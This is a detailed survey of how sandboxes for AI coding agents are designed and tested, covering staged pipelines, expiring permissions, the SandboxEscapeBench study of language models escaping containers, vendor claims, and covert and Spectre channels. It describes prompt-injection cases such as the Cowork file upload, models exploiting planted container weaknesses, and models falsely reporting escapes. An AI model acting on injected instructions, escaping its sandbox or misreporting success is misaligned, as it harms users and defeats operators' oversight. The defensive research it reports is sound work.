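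Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug that a stranger has described on a public website. A simple program downloads the description. This program has network access, but it can't read the project and doesn't interpret the text. The agent's commands run in a second stage, which can read the description and the project but has no network access. An instruction hidden in the description might lead the agent to write bad code, but the agent's commands can't send the project anywhere.

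The difficulty returns when somebody wants to publish the fix. A third stage with network access would receive the second stage's output, which could contain passwords as well as code, so someone must check it first. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe, and that the person who divides the task is responsible for dividing it soundly.

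They tested Sandlock with ten checks:

- Four covered files. Reading and writing failed outside the permitted folders and succeeded inside them.
- Two covered the network. A connection to an unlisted host failed, and one to a listed host succeeded.
- Two covered stages. One stage could not read a private folder that its neighbour could.
- Two covered limits on memory and the number of processes, and both limits held.

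All ten tests gave the expected result. The first eight pair a forbidden action with a permitted one, which is close to a positive control. None involved a language model or a prompt injection. The tests support the claim that Sandlock enforces a given separation, but they don't show that developers can divide real tasks this way and still finish them.

Speed matters because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and every additional stage has to start. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial program (median of 20 runs), while Docker took about 44 times as long overall. The Redis database ran at almost normal speed under Sandlock. Sending each network message through the supervisor added about 35 microseconds to a round trip, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and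 recommend a microVM where hostile tenants share a machine.

### Permissions that end with their purpose

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) divides permissions over time, whereas stages divide them between processes. An agent may need a file for five minutes but keep access to it for the whole task. An attacker who misleads the agent in the second hour can then use permissions left over from the first hour.

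PORTICO, the system Santos-Grueiro built, is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, placed between the model and its tools. It works from a contract for each task, which lists the permissions available at the start, those the agent may request, the events that end them, and actions that are always forbidden. In the paper's main example, the agent has to pass a new timeout option from one source file to another:

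1. At the start, the agent can use the first source file, its test file and the test command.
2. The agent tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract never allows them.
3. The agent asks for the second source file. The contract lists it as available on request, so PORTICO issues handles, which are tokens that each cover one resource, certain actions and one period of access.
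4. The agent reads and edits the file using the handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO started them itself, so it trusts the result and cancels the handles.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

A handle works much like Hardy's capability, since it both identifies the file and permits the access. The model's own statements do not end or extend a permission, even if an injected instruction makes it output a claim that the task is finished or that a file is needed for some good reason.

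Santos-Grueiro ran most of the tests with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, repeating each scenario five times. Suite A has 17 scenarios with tempting forbidden resources within reach. Suite B has 37 coding tasks, many of which need temporary extra access. Suite C has 14 legitimate tasks presented among hostile or misleading material.

| Condition | Suite A: runs with a forbidden effect | Suite B: tasks completed | Suite C: runs that stayed within the contract |
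|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% | 69% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% | 70% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% | 70% |
| PORTICO, starting permissions only | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% | 100% |

The coarse sandbox restricted files, network connections and processes, yet most of its runs in Suite A still included something the contract forbade. This supports the fourth view, although the scenarios were designed to provoke such violations. PORTICO's zero violation counts show only that it enforced its contracts, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation. Santos-Grueiro also tested faulty contracts, and PORTICO enforced the faults too, as expected.

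A better-controlled test isolates the effect of ending permissions. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six other cases, the agent tried to use an old handle to change a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside host. PORTICO blocked all six, while the other version carried them out, which serves as a positive control. Scores came from a separate answer file that PORTICO never read. Santos-Grueiro describes these as targeted checks, which don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

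Whether hiding unavailable permissions from the model helps is less clear. In one set of 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden requests, while a version that enforced the same rules but showed the model many more options blocked 84. In a smaller set, PORTICO blocked 48 and the other version blocked 39. Neither version let a forbidden action through in either set, so the security came from checking each action when the agent attempted it.

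Santos-Grueiro also used 14 tasks on real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Every condition, even full access, completed all of them without a violation, so these runs show only that PORTICO works with real project layouts. In additional runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42, while the version that never cancelled permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early, and sometimes the model didn't ask for it again.

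PORTICO depends on every action passing through it and on correctly identifying what each command will do, which is hard for shell commands. It also needs an ordinary sandbox beneath it. Cancelling a permission doesn't undo what the agent did with it. If the agent changed a file that an editor extension later runs, the change remains after the handle expires. Only a contract that forbids the change, or a limit on the extension, would prevent the harm.

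### Whether the sandbox failed

Defenders of sandboxes reply that most of these are failures of the policy around a sandbox that worked as designed. If the rules allow the agent to write in the project, a sandbox that lets it write there is working. If an extension runs unreviewed files, that is a flaw in the extension. Modal, a cloud company whose sandboxes the OpenAI agents used during the July incident, took this position. Its chief technology officer said in a statement to Reuters, quoted by Willison, that a customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and that Modal's isolation was not compromised. If so, stronger isolation would not have helped, and the customer needed to require a login.

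Sometimes the disagreement is only about whether to call a flaw a sandbox escape. Pillar's researchers describe their findings as a problem of trust and avoid calling them classic escapes, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*. But the public record of a Cursor flaw involving Docker, apparently the one Pillar found, uses the title "Sandbox escape", according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026). The flaw let an agent read and change the user's home directory and run commands on the laptop. Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0.

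When choosing what to build, it helps to ask whether the harm would still be possible if the boundary had no flaws and the permissions stayed the same. Such a boundary would prevent the harm from Antigravity's allow-by-default rules, so the remedy there is a stricter boundary. The harm in the project-file findings would still be possible. A developer could move the agent into a microVM and still share the project folder with the laptop. Escapes would become harder, but the editor extension would still run the altered file. The developer would have to move the extension inside the sandbox too, stop the agent from changing that file, or check the file before anything outside uses it.

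The wording of a guarantee can also determine whether anyone builds the remedy. The team responsible for a sandbox may treat the extension as out of scope, while the extension's developers assume that project files are trustworthy. Each group can justify its position, but nobody checks the file. Stating the property precisely exposes this gap. In all four project-file cases, it is true that "no process in this sandbox can write outside the project" but false that "nothing this agent does can run a command outside the sandbox." A vendor can honestly make the first claim while a customer understands it as the second.

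The fourth view has its own difficulty, because "everything the output can reach" has no natural limit. Code that an agent writes today may run on a company's servers for years. Even NVIDIA leaves inaccurate or manipulated output out of its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility. Taken literally, the view would mean nobody could ever call an agent's sandbox secure. A workable version would list the programs that act on the agent's files, the services it can contact and the credentials it can use, with a stated limit for each. Cohen and colleagues want buyers to ask vendors for much of this list, including which programs outside the sandbox trust what the agent writes.

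## What a passed test suite shows

A list of the programs, services and credentials that an agent can reach gives testers something definite to test, but people disagree about how much to conclude when every test passes. Dijkstra (1970) gives the best-known answer in *Notes on Structured Programming*, that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

Dijkstra supported the remark with arithmetic in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, and the machine did about 2^14 multiplications a second, so trying every pair would take 2^40 seconds, or more than 30,000 years. Any feasible test would cover a negligible share of the pairs and could miss whole classes of critical cases. A sandbox is even harder to cover, because each possible input is an entire program.

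Dijkstra knew of exceptions to his remark. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. A program could, for example, make the same upload attempt under every combination of a sandbox's on-off settings. That would cover all the settings for that one attempt, but another program could still try a different way out. Dijkstra's other exception is that people who study a mechanism's internal structure may be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

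### How much a clean record rules out

Without such an argument, testers can still make a weaker claim, that breaches are rare. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of breaching the sandbox, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row find nothing is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

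p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the breach rate. For large n it is close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | An example of that many trials | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One long attack by one attacker | 95% |
| 5 | Five runs of one model on one task | 45% |
| 18 | The attempts in the laptop network test | 15% |
| 51 | A suite the size of SandboxEval | 6% |
| 300 | One trial a night for ten months | 1% |

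Even 51 passes out of 51 are compatible with a breach in about one attempt in 18.

Attackers can also make repeated attempts, so a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, over 300 independent attempts. A tester with 300 clean trials therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker with 300 attempts gets in. If the tester has n clean trials and the attacker will make m attempts, the attacker's overall chance could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(m/n). Keeping that figure below 5% takes about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker will make, or roughly 17,500 trials for 300 attempts.

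### Testers choose the cases, and attackers choose the attack

Even these bounds usually don't apply to a control test suite. They depend on the trials being a random sample of the attempts the attacker will make. Testers test the routes they can think of, and an attacker looks for one they missed.

Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible escape routes and one is open. A tester who tries 51 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it, so the suite will probably pass. The tester reports that at most 6% of routes are open, which is true, since the real share is 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the open route can use it every time, no matter how many others are closed.

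Test attempts are often not independent, either. The laptop test made 18 attempts, three on each of six routes. A fixed rule that blocks an attempt once will normally block the same attempt again, so the developer has closer to six observations than 18. The bound for six observations is 39%.

The bound fits better where chance affects the result, as with a flaw that depends on the exact timing of two events. It also fits better for attacks by a language model, which may produce a different attack each time it is given the same prompt.

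### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, used language models as attackers. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. It has 18 tasks, each with a weakness that they planted deliberately and that has a known exploit:

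- Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. In one, an account has more permissions than it needs.
- Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, such as a container with access to Docker's control interface.
- Six concern the kernel, and include flaws that its developers fixed years ago.

The model gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights there, and a network connection but no search tool. It is told to escape, but not what the weakness is. To succeed, it must submit the exact line of text stored in a file on the host. The exact match matters because some models reported escapes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for false claims.

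The "host" is a virtual machine that the researchers intended to have no known weaknesses, so a model that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox. As a positive control, they gave a model the solution to each task and checked that it could then succeed.

The threat model excludes attacks on the virtual machine's own boundary, leaks through hardware, and attempts to persuade the people running the test. The tasks contain no planted flaws that are new to researchers. Nobody monitors the model during a run, so it doesn't need to hide what it does.

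Each model attempted each task five times. The original nine models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per run. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers later added newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. A security expert rated each task's difficulty by how long a professional would need, from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours). Two other experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed.

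| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit per run | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 66% | 86% |
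| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 14% | 33% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| All scored runs | 18 | 49% | 52% | 66% | 68% | 64% | 84% |

The easiest tasks are mostly configuration mistakes that developers make when they set up a container in a hurry, and the larger models exploited them almost every time. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of its runs. Level 4 was harder for the models than level 5, so the time a human expert needs doesn't reliably predict how hard a task is for a model.

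Level 4 is also a useful check on the zero-failure bound, because its containers have a known vulnerability. The published intervals imply that the 12 models other than Mythos Preview had 117 scored runs on the two tasks, all without success. If those runs were random trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.5%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so the bound could only describe attackers like the other 12 models.

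For a single task with no successes in five runs, Marchand and colleagues give an interval that extends to 43%, close to the 45% in the table of bounds. Their overall intervals are harder to justify as estimates for new weaknesses. For Opus 4.5 they give 39% to 59%, treating 90 runs as separate trials. But Opus 4.5 either succeeded every time or failed every time on 16 of the 18 tasks, so further runs on a task mostly repeated the first result. The number of different weaknesses, 18, is therefore a better guide than the number of runs to how much the results show about a new weakness.

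A model may also fail because it stops early. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in about half. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens, and it often refused to continue without further authorization. Withstanding such a model is weak evidence that a container is secure, since an attacker could choose a model that doesn't refuse. Attackers may also do better when they know the weakness in advance. When the researchers disclosed it, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, though GPT-5's hardly changed.

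### Unintended routes in the test setup

During development, models found four ways to solve tasks without using the intended weakness. Two relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine around the container. The other two used a different kernel flaw from the one the researchers intended. The researchers replaced the credentials, turned off password logins, and removed one kernel feature and one of the container's privileges.

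Security specialists built this escape test, and their setup still had openings they hadn't listed. A team testing its own sandbox should expect the same. The researchers found the unlisted openings by reading the records of successful escapes. If every attempt had failed, they would have had no such records, and the openings might have remained.

The same finding makes the scores harder to interpret. A success shows that the model escaped the sandbox, but someone has to read the record to learn which skill it used.

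### What changed with Mythos Preview

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which describes the first results, states that no model solved the hardest scenarios. But in the full results, Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs on one level-5 task. Mythos Preview, which appeared within two months of the paper's publication, solved all 18 tasks at least once.

The size of the jump from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview depends on whether one counts tasks or runs. Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks (56%) at least once, compared with 100% of tasks for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 runs, which is 49% of the 90 planned runs and 52% of the 84 with a score, compared with 84% of runs for Mythos Preview. Marchand and colleagues give 49% as Opus 4.5's overall success rate, but they use 56% when comparing it with Mythos Preview's 100%. They describe the 56% as a share of runs, but it fits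 the results only as a share of tasks.

In both comparisons, the better model also had a budget 40 times as large. Of the four models with that larger budget, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of runs and the others in 64% to 68%. Because these four had the same budget, that gap comes from differences between the models.

The effect of the budget is harder to isolate. Opus 4.6 did 14 points better than Opus 4.5, but nobody ran Opus 4.5 with 100 million tokens, so some of those points may come from the extra budget. Marchand and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. On hard tasks, the newer models' results eventually levelled off.

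That levelling off may not reflect a limit in the models' skill, because they often crashed the sandbox in the middle of an attack. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended this way. The researchers count a crash as a failure, since the model didn't get the text and a real operator would probably notice. This is reasonable for a claim about confidentiality but would be wrong for one about availability. In 18 failed runs by the newer models, the virtual machine acting as the host stopped responding, which on a shared server could interrupt other customers' work.

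The first results would have gone out of date even if the 18 weaknesses had stayed the same. Evidence from a simple control test goes out of date when somebody changes the sandbox or the system beneath it, and evidence that an attacker failed also goes out of date when attackers improve.

The benchmark measures how well a model can exploit known mistakes. Every task contains a weakness by design, so a low score doesn't mean the container is safe, and no score shows whether a correctly configured, fully updated container is secure. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the results as the likelihood of a breach in a defended system. They also advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their results strongly support this advice for containers with old kernels or careless settings. For well-maintained containers, the argument for it depends more on the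 size of the kernel they share with the host.

### Edera's "zero escapes"

Edera sells a product that runs each container in its own small virtual machine, called a zone. In its *Container Escape Benchmark*, the company describes trying the same 18 scenarios on zones. It claims zero escapes in the headline and reports that it blocked 16 of the scenarios outright.

One of the other two is a kernel attack that Edera calls "mitigated", apparently because it can affect the zone's own kernel but not the host's. If this description is right, the result is consistent with the headline.

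The attack did work in the last scenario, in which an operator shares the host's file system with a zone. Code in the zone can then read and change the host's files, and Edera did both on its test system. The benchmark counts reading a file on the host as a successful attack.

Edera's count of zero applies only to properly configured deployments, where nobody shares host folders in this way. A security claim may include such an assumption, and Edera states it openly. But Edera doesn't make the same allowance for Docker. It counts all 18 scenarios as exploitable there, although a Docker user can also decline to share the folder, and could remove most of the other weaknesses by changing settings or installing updates. Edera also argues that the kernel shared with the host is the root cause in every scenario. The shared folder is a counterexample, since it exposed the host even though the zone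 had its own kernel.

The statement that language models "escaped Docker 18 times" is also inaccurate, because 18 is the number of scenarios. Edera attributes the results to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which together solved ten of those scenarios. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded in 44 runs.

Edera ran 14 scenarios on a live system and judged the other four from the system's design. It says it tried known techniques itself, and infers that a model's escape rate would fall from about 50% to zero. Some of those techniques attack runc, a program Edera doesn't use, so their failure reveals little about flaws in the software it does use. Some live tests give stronger evidence because the attack ran and changed settings in the zone's kernel without affecting the host's, which shows that the attack wasn't simply broken.

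In the most demanding test, which was run separately, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 full rights inside a zone, documentation of the architecture and answers to its questions, and told it to read a file on the host. The model could try anything except a shared host folder, and after several days it had not succeeded. This result is more informative than replays of old exploits because the model could adapt to the product. It was still one run by one model, and the upper bound on the escape rate after one trial without an escape is 95%. The conclusion that the model had exhausted every route it could reach is based partly on the model's own assessment. Edera doesn't report how many tokens the model used.

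The evidence better supports the claim that, when operators share no host folders, none of 17 known techniques reached the host, based on live tests of 13 and analysis of the design for the other four. Edera could add that one model also failed to reach the host in an open-ended attempt lasting days.

### Claims that evidence can refute

Broad and narrow claims differ partly in their logic. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the premise that people can observe that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. One escape can therefore refute "this sandbox is secure", but nothing can refute "this sandbox is insecure", because ten years without a known escape may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet.

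Herley extends this to advice about protections by using sets. Let Y be the set of systems that will never suffer a breach, and X the set of systems that use a microVM.

- "A microVM is sufficient for security" means that every member of X is in Y. One breached microVM refutes it.
- "A microVM is necessary for security" means that every member of Y is in X. To refute it, somebody would have to find a system without a microVM that will never suffer a breach. Nobody can observe that, because "never" has no end date.

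Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. This doesn't refute the advice that a secure password must be longer, since someone might guess his password tomorrow.

Edera makes claims of both kinds. An escape would refute its claim that zones contain the code running in them. Edera also argues that companies can't depend on a boundary like a container's, and a container that lasted ten years without a breach wouldn't refute that.

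Herley is concerned that precautions accumulate. A new attack can justify another protection, but no observation can show that a protection is unnecessary, so people never drop any and have no good way to rank them. No observation can refute even the milder claim that a protection "improves security". If people who use it fare no better than people who don't, its supporters can reply that the attack it guards against hasn't happened yet.

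His remedy is to state the conditions under which the protection should make a visible difference. The laptop network test does this, because if a marker file arrives whether the network limit is on or off, the limit does not work on that route.

Proofs are a harder case for Herley's argument. He holds that a claim can be immune to contradiction or can describe experience, but not both. A theorem about a model of a kernel is immune to contradiction. But anyone who applies it to a real machine also assumes that the machine matches the model, and an attack can show this assumption is wrong. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, call it a common error to treat mathematical guarantees as properties of real systems. Herley doesn't think this makes proofs useless. They can establish that a design is sufficient under stated assumptions,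 which is sometimes all an engineer needs.

Testing can also check predictions that follow from a proof with a clear scope. *The HACMS program*, a paper about using formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs, describes an example. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that he had found in various C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. Its bugs were in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in the description of the hardware that the proof assumed. In six years of processor time, Regehr's tests found none of the bugs in CompCert's verified middle section that they had found in that section of every other compiler.

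The proof therefore implied that testers would not find such errors in the verified part, and they found none despite a serious attempt. The bugs they did find showed where the proof's coverage ended. Random programs are a milder test than a determined attacker, but the case suggests that proofs and tests work well together, because the proof covers inputs that nobody tried and the tests check whether its assumptions match the real system.

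Narrow claims avoid much of Herley's difficulty. The developer's statement about 18 blocked attempts on one laptop concerns the past, so it is either true or false. To rely on it tomorrow, the developer has to assume that the same software with the same settings will block the same attempts again. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed rule, and anyone can check it by rerunning the test.

Böhme (2024) argues in *Guarantees in Security* that good performance on a benchmark never means that a defence works in general or will keep working. He recommends looking for counterexamples, which are attacks that the defence misses. After finding one, engineers should fix both the system and the method that failed to catch the flaw, then look for the next. For example, after the empty-allowlist fault in Anthropic's package, its developers could repair the package and also change their test suite to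 try every setting empty, which would cover more than a regression test for that one fault.

Böhme also thinks people must assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. Herley's reasoning implies that no observation could refute this. It is a prudent working assumption because it keeps people looking for flaws, but an operator can't use it to choose between two large systems or to decide when to stop testing.

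### Tests that would settle more

Hidden tests would make a pass more informative. A developer who knows the tests in advance can fix those exact cases and leave similar ones open. AISI keeps a private set of escape tasks for its own evaluations, whereas Edera knew all 18 public scenarios before it tried them. If a sandbox passes the public tests and fails many of the hidden ones, its developers have probably fitted it to the public suite. But outsiders can't inspect hidden tests for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever runs them.

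Attackers who can change their approach also provide better evidence than a fixed list of attempts, provided the testers state the budget. Many of the original SandboxEscapeBench runs cost about a dollar, so 300 attempts might cost about $300. The length of each attempt matters as well as the number. A few long attempts would work better than many short ones on tasks where successful runs all needed a similar, substantial number of tokens, while repetition would help more on tasks where short attempts sometimes succeeded. Readers can assess a result such as "A named model failed in 20 runs of 100 million tokens each, with access to the source code", whereas "A leading model failed to escape" could describe almost any amount of effort. If those 20 runs are independent, the upper bound on that attacker's success rate is about 14% per run.

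Test results should also expire. The result of a control test should expire when the tool, its settings or the operating system next changes. The result of a test against an attacker should also expire when a clearly more capable model is released, which took about two months for SandboxEscapeBench. Testers may not hear about every such change, so it is sensible to set a fixed expiry date as well.

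A coverage argument can add the most, because it gives a reason to think that a few tests represent all the others. This is Dijkstra's point about internal structure. Suppose a sandbox gives commands no network device at all, only a channel to a proxy. The claim that the commands can connect only to permitted sites then depends on three smaller claims:

1. The commands have no network device.
2. The channel leads only to the proxy.
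3. The proxy refuses every site that isn't on the allowlist.

The developer can check the first by listing the devices inside the sandbox, and the second by examining the channel and trying to reach something else through it. For the third, they can read the code that compares a requested site with the allowlist and test each path through it. If that code treats all unlisted sites alike, testing a thousand of them would show little more than testing one.

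An assurance case can record this reasoning because, as *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* explains, it includes arguments for why each piece of evidence supports its claim. A reviewer can then challenge the argument as well as the tests, perhaps by asking whether the proxy handles a misspelled name differently from an unlisted one. The argument can still fail if its list of smaller claims is incomplete. For example, if a program outside the sandbox reads the project and uploads it, the files will reach the internet even if all three claims are true.

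## When a guarantee's assumptions fail in use

A complete argument can still fail if one of its assumptions is false on the machine where the sandbox runs. A theorem about the sandbox remains true, but it gives no reason to believe that the security property holds on that machine. Critics of proofs and architectural arguments think this happens so often that neither should count as a guarantee for a real machine. Supporters think it is a reason to write the assumptions down and check them.

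### Lampson's confinement problem

The dispute is clearest for leaks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program, called a service, whose owner the customer doesn't trust. The confinement problem is how to let the service work on the data without passing any of it to its owner. The customer can notice bad work from the wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

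Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places where the service can write something that another program reads later, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels carry information by design. Lampson's example is the bill, since the owner gets a copy and the service can encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels have nothing to do with communication. The service can vary how heavily it uses the disk, for example, and another program can notice the computer slowing down and speeding up.

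Storage channels are harder to list than they look. Many systems stop one program from opening a file while another is changing it. Two programs can use that rule to communicate if one opens or closes the file and the other checks whether its own attempt to open it fails. The system works correctly throughout, and *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise observes that covert channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working as intended.

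Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, leaked files through a legitimate channel. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude uploaded other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. This resembles masking, Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels, in which the customer, rather than the service, decides what goes into them.

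Lampson also gave a rule that would stop every leak by forbidding the confined program from calling any other program. He called it impractical because it rules out even requests to the operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. A claim that "no information gets out" therefore assumes that the designers' list of channels is complete.

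### How fast a channel leaks

Blocking a covert channel can mean slowing programs down or adding extra disk activity to hide the real pattern. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how many bits per second the channel can carry, which adds less overhead.

Whether a limit is low enough depends on the secret. At one bit a second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes. A megabyte of source code, which is eight million bits, takes about three months. The other two rates in this table come from attacks on a cloud service, described below.

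| Rate | 256-bit key | One megabyte of source code |
|---|---|---|
| 120 bits an hour | 2 hours 8 minutes | 7.6 years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 93 days |
| 12 bits a second | 21 seconds | 7.7 days |

An operator can use such figures to decide how often to replace keys. If a channel leaks at most one bit a minute and the operator replaces a 256-bit key every hour, an attacker learns at most 60 bits of each key, leaving at least 2^196 possibilities to try. Source code is harder to protect this way because it can't be replaced every hour. A short secret may leak completely before it is replaced, since a random password of six lowercase letters holds only about 28 bits.

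According to Purdue University's lecture slides on Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson, Lipner thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. One way to close timing channels would be to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. Lipner doubted that this was possible, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Cloudflare encountered the same difficulty about fifty years later, after processors turned out to contain a serious timing channel.

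### Spectre

Reading memory is slow compared with computing, so a modern processor doesn't always wait for data. When a program reaches a branch, such as "if this address is permitted, read it", the processor guesses the outcome and works ahead, which is called speculative execution. This saves time when the guess is right, and when it's wrong the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

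In January 2018, Google's Project Zero and others disclosed attacks showing that a program can find traces of a discarded path. Programmers had assumed there were none, and the developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, write that speculation was supposed to be invisible to programs. The processor restores the registers and memory contents that a program can officially see, but data it read on the discarded path may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Cached data takes less time to read, so a program can time its own reads to work out what the discarded path touched.

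A sandbox's check can be correct and still fail to protect a secret. The check blocks the forbidden read, but the processor may already have performed it speculatively and left a trace that depends on the secret. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports attacks that could read arbitrary memory in the victim's process, on processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. According to the paper, speculative execution violates the assumptions behind several security mechanisms, including process separation, containers and just-in-time compilers for JavaScript.

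Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, describe the problem mathematically. Let σ be the official state of a program, and let μ be the full internal state of the processor, including its cache. A function R gives the official state that corresponds to each internal state. Two internal states can have the same official state, so that

R(μ₀) = R(μ₁) although μ₀ ≠ μ₁.

Suppose a program ends in μ₀ if a secret bit is 0 and in μ₁ if it is 1. In a proof about official states, the two endings are identical, so the bit does not leak. But if the next step takes longer from μ₁ than from μ₀, anyone who can time that step can learn the bit. Noninterference has the same gap when time is not counted as an output.

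Timing attacks were well known before 2018, but they revealed only computations that a program was supposed to perform, so engineers could protect encryption code and leave most other software alone. Spectre also exposes data that no program is using at the time. Mcilroy and colleagues classify these vulnerabilities as fundamental design flaws, because the processors followed their specifications. A processor could therefore satisfy the usual premise that "the hardware is correct", as its designers understood it, and still leak data.

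Spectre undermined only some of the earlier proofs. It lets code read data it shouldn't, but the processor discards anything written on a mispredicted path, so the 1993 theorem that a module can't write outside its region is still useful. Claims that a language or compiler can keep data secret from other code in the same process are in doubt, because Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that no known software measures fully protect such data on current hardware.

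### From isolation within a process to isolation between processes

Browsers had relied on this kind of protection. Pages from different websites could share a process, and the JavaScript engine's checks kept each page from accessing the others' data. V8's developers spent considerable effort on software defences, but according to Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018), by May 2018 they were increasingly convinced that there was no viable alternative to Site Isolation, in which Chrome puts different sites in different processes.

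Chrome's engineers now assume that code from a web page can read everything in its own process, and they try to keep anything the page's site shouldn't have out of that process. This assumption is safer than the old one because it stays true if someone discovers another way to read within a process. The design greatly reduces what an attacker can reach from a web page, but it still relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart, and *Spectre Attacks* lists process separation among the mechanisms affected.

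Cloudflare kept isolation within a process for its Workers service, which runs customers' JavaScript on its servers. Tens of thousands of customers can share one process, which lets programs start quickly and saves resources. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, describes how the company tried to make Spectre impractical without giving each customer a separate process. It stopped the clock that programs can read from advancing while they compute, banned multithreading, and in 2021 added a detector that moves suspicious programs into their own processes.

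Researchers tested these defences on the live service in 2024 and early 2025, and Cloudflare published the research in August 2026. The researchers attacked a program they controlled and recovered a login token they had placed there. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), the paper about the attack, reports a leak rate of up to 12 bits a second with 99.16% accuracy. That maximum is 360 times the rate of an earlier attack, which leaked 120 bits an hour.

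At that accuracy, one pass over a 256-bit key would get about two bits wrong on average, and the chance of getting every bit right is 0.9916^256, or about 12%. This error rate gives the key little protection, because an attacker can read each bit three times and take the majority. If errors are independent, that raises the chance of getting the whole key right to about 95% and takes roughly a minute.

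Two of the defence's assumptions had failed. Freezing the local clock doesn't help if the program can contact a server with its own clock, a concern Lipner had raised about time outside the system. The detector moved a program only after a run ended, but the attack could keep one run going for hours.

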